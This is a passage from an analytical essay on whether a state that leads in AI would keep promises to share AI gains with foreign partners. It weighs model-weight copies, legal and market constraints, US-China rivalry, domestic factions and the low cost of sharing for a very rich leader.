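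But if the leader has let a partner download model weights, the partner still has its copy after the leader breaks its promise. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If such copying lets rivals keep up cheaply, the leader's advantage in software is less durable than control of a copper deposit.

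How much a copy protects a partner depends largely on how long it remains useful. A partner could test this by running the model it downloaded last year and comparing it with what the leader now offers. If the old model can still do most of the same tasks, the partner has already received a secure share of the gains. If it is nearly worthless after a year, or needs computers that only the leader can supply, the partner depends on the leader almost as much as it would without a copy.

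### If courts and markets lose their hold

The former shareholders of Yukos recovered very little, but they could search for Russian property in London and Brussels. A country that led in AI and earned almost all its income at home might own little abroad except embassies, which creditors can't seize. It might also be strong enough to make other governments protect any other property it had there. Belgium and France changed their laws in ways that helped Russia, even though Russia was much less important to their economies than the AI leader would be.

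Markets could lose their influence in a similar way. Several American states resumed paying their debts in the 1840s because they wanted to borrow again. A government that could finance everything from the profits of AI wouldn't have that motive. If it had more capital than it could use, it also wouldn't worry much about frightening off foreign investors.

Neither change had clearly happened by late 2026. Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion from outside investors, and the US government was still borrowing heavily. A partner could watch how much of the leader's income came from foreign customers, how much property it kept abroad, and how much it still borrowed. The best test would be a broken promise to another country. If foreign judges enforced their rulings and investors demanded higher returns afterwards, the old constraints would still have some force. A new partner should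 not expect better treatment than that country got if governments rewrote their laws to excuse the leader and investors did not react.

### More than one leader

A partner has a much better chance of receiving its promised share if several AI leaders stay close in capability. A leader that cheats a chip supplier would then risk the supplier sending its next shipment to a rival, so it has more to lose by breaking its promise. It also can't expect to become dominant soon, so more future cooperation is at stake.

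OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competing at the top of the industry in 2026, but all three are American. Their competition protects a foreign partner only as long as the US government lets them compete for that partner's business. The government restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and it could do the same to the other companies. A partner worried about the US government needs an alternative outside the United States, most plausibly China.

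China has caught up quickly at least once. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public, and anyone could download its weights. This is only one example, and it is old by AI standards. Measuring a lead in months can also mislead, because if AI research speeds up tenfold, a four-month lead will contain as much progress as a lead of more than three years does now.

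Minnich (2025) argues in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer* that rivalry between the United States and China will probably give developing countries more opportunities to obtain technology. Each power wants these countries' support, so they can ask for better terms. But he compares great powers to the few firms that dominate a market, which can collude as well as compete. If Washington and Beijing made a broad deal, both might stop competing for other countries' support. A partner country should therefore not rely on their rivalry as a permanent safeguard.

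The rivalry that makes an AI leader keep its promises could also increase the chance of a disaster that leaves no gains to share. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can gain an advantage by putting less effort into safety. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while close rivals have more reason to cut safety in order to win.

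### Factions inside the leading state

Even a dominant state contains parties, companies and regions with different interests. If a promise to share gains benefits a powerful group at home, as Bostrom hopes wide share ownership would, that group may defend the promise even when the state no longer needs its foreign partner.

But domestic rivalry can also destroy a bargain that would benefit the whole country. Powell shows that this can happen when a conflict helps the faction in power to stay there. Suppose the gains from AI are worth 100, and the leading state has a 90% chance of winning a conflict that would destroy 20 of that. Its expected gain from the conflict is 72, so the country as a whole would be willing to share up to 28 with its partner to avoid one.

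The ruling party cares about its own share of the country's gains. Suppose it controls 90% of them while in office and 10% otherwise. If it keeps the promise, it has an even chance of staying in office, so it expects to control half of whatever the country keeps. If it starts a contest and wins, its chance of staying in office rises to 80%, and its expected share rises to 74%. The contest is then worth 53.3 to the party. For the deal to match that, the country would have to keep 106.6, which is more than there is to divide.

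If the party instead controls 60% of the gains in office and 40% out of office, a contest is worth only 40.3 to it, and it will accept a deal that leaves the country with at least about 81. The partner can then get up to 19, compared with the 8 it could expect from a contest. So a divided leading state is a safer counterpart when parties don't lose much by losing an election. If AI gives whoever holds office control over nearly all the gains, factions are more likely to fight over the promise than to protect it.

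### Sharing that costs the leader little

A leader might also keep its promise because it had become so rich that it hardly noticed the cost. Bostrom imagines a future in which people can use the resources of other galaxies. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone now alive could have about ten solar systems. A government could achieve something similar by spending a fraction of one per cent of national income on foreign aid.

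The argument holds even without the resources of other galaxies. Suppose AI raised the income of the United States from $30 trillion a year to $300 trillion. One per cent of that would be $3 trillion, or about $380 a year for each person living elsewhere. Many of the poorest people in the world would gain a great deal, and the average American would still be almost ten times as rich as before.

A fixed payment becomes easier to afford as the leader's income grows. The $15 billion promised in the chip deal is 0.05% of an income of $30 trillion but only 0.005% of $300 trillion. A promise to hand over a tenth of all AI profits doesn't become easier to afford in the same way, because the payment grows with the profits. The partner therefore has an awkward choice between a fixed sum that a rich leader could easily pay and a percentage that would give the partner a real share of an extraordinary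 success.

Governments also do not automatically become more generous as giving becomes easier to afford. By OECD figures, rich countries gave about 0.5% of their national income in aid in the early 1960s and 0.37% in 2023, even though they had become several times richer by then. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency.

The argument is stronger if many people or organisations control the wealth, because only one of them needs to be generous. If ten owners each had a 20% chance of being generous, and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would give would be 89%, compared with 20% if one government controlled everything. But owners in the same country might all face the same pressure not to give, which would make the advantage of having ten smaller.

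Bostrom doubts that this argument is decisive. Someone else might have a claim to the distant resources, and nobody knows how today's charities, governments and philanthropists would behave after such a change. A country deciding now whether to race might find shares in an AI company more reassuring than the prospect of resources from distant galaxies.

Some partners also want things that a rich leader can't easily give. A government may want more military power than its neighbour, or a say in how the leader uses its AI. The leader can make every country richer, but it can't give every country a higher rank than its rivals, and sharing control would limit its own freedom however rich it became. So a very rich leader's promise to send money is easier to believe than its promise to let others block something it wants to do.
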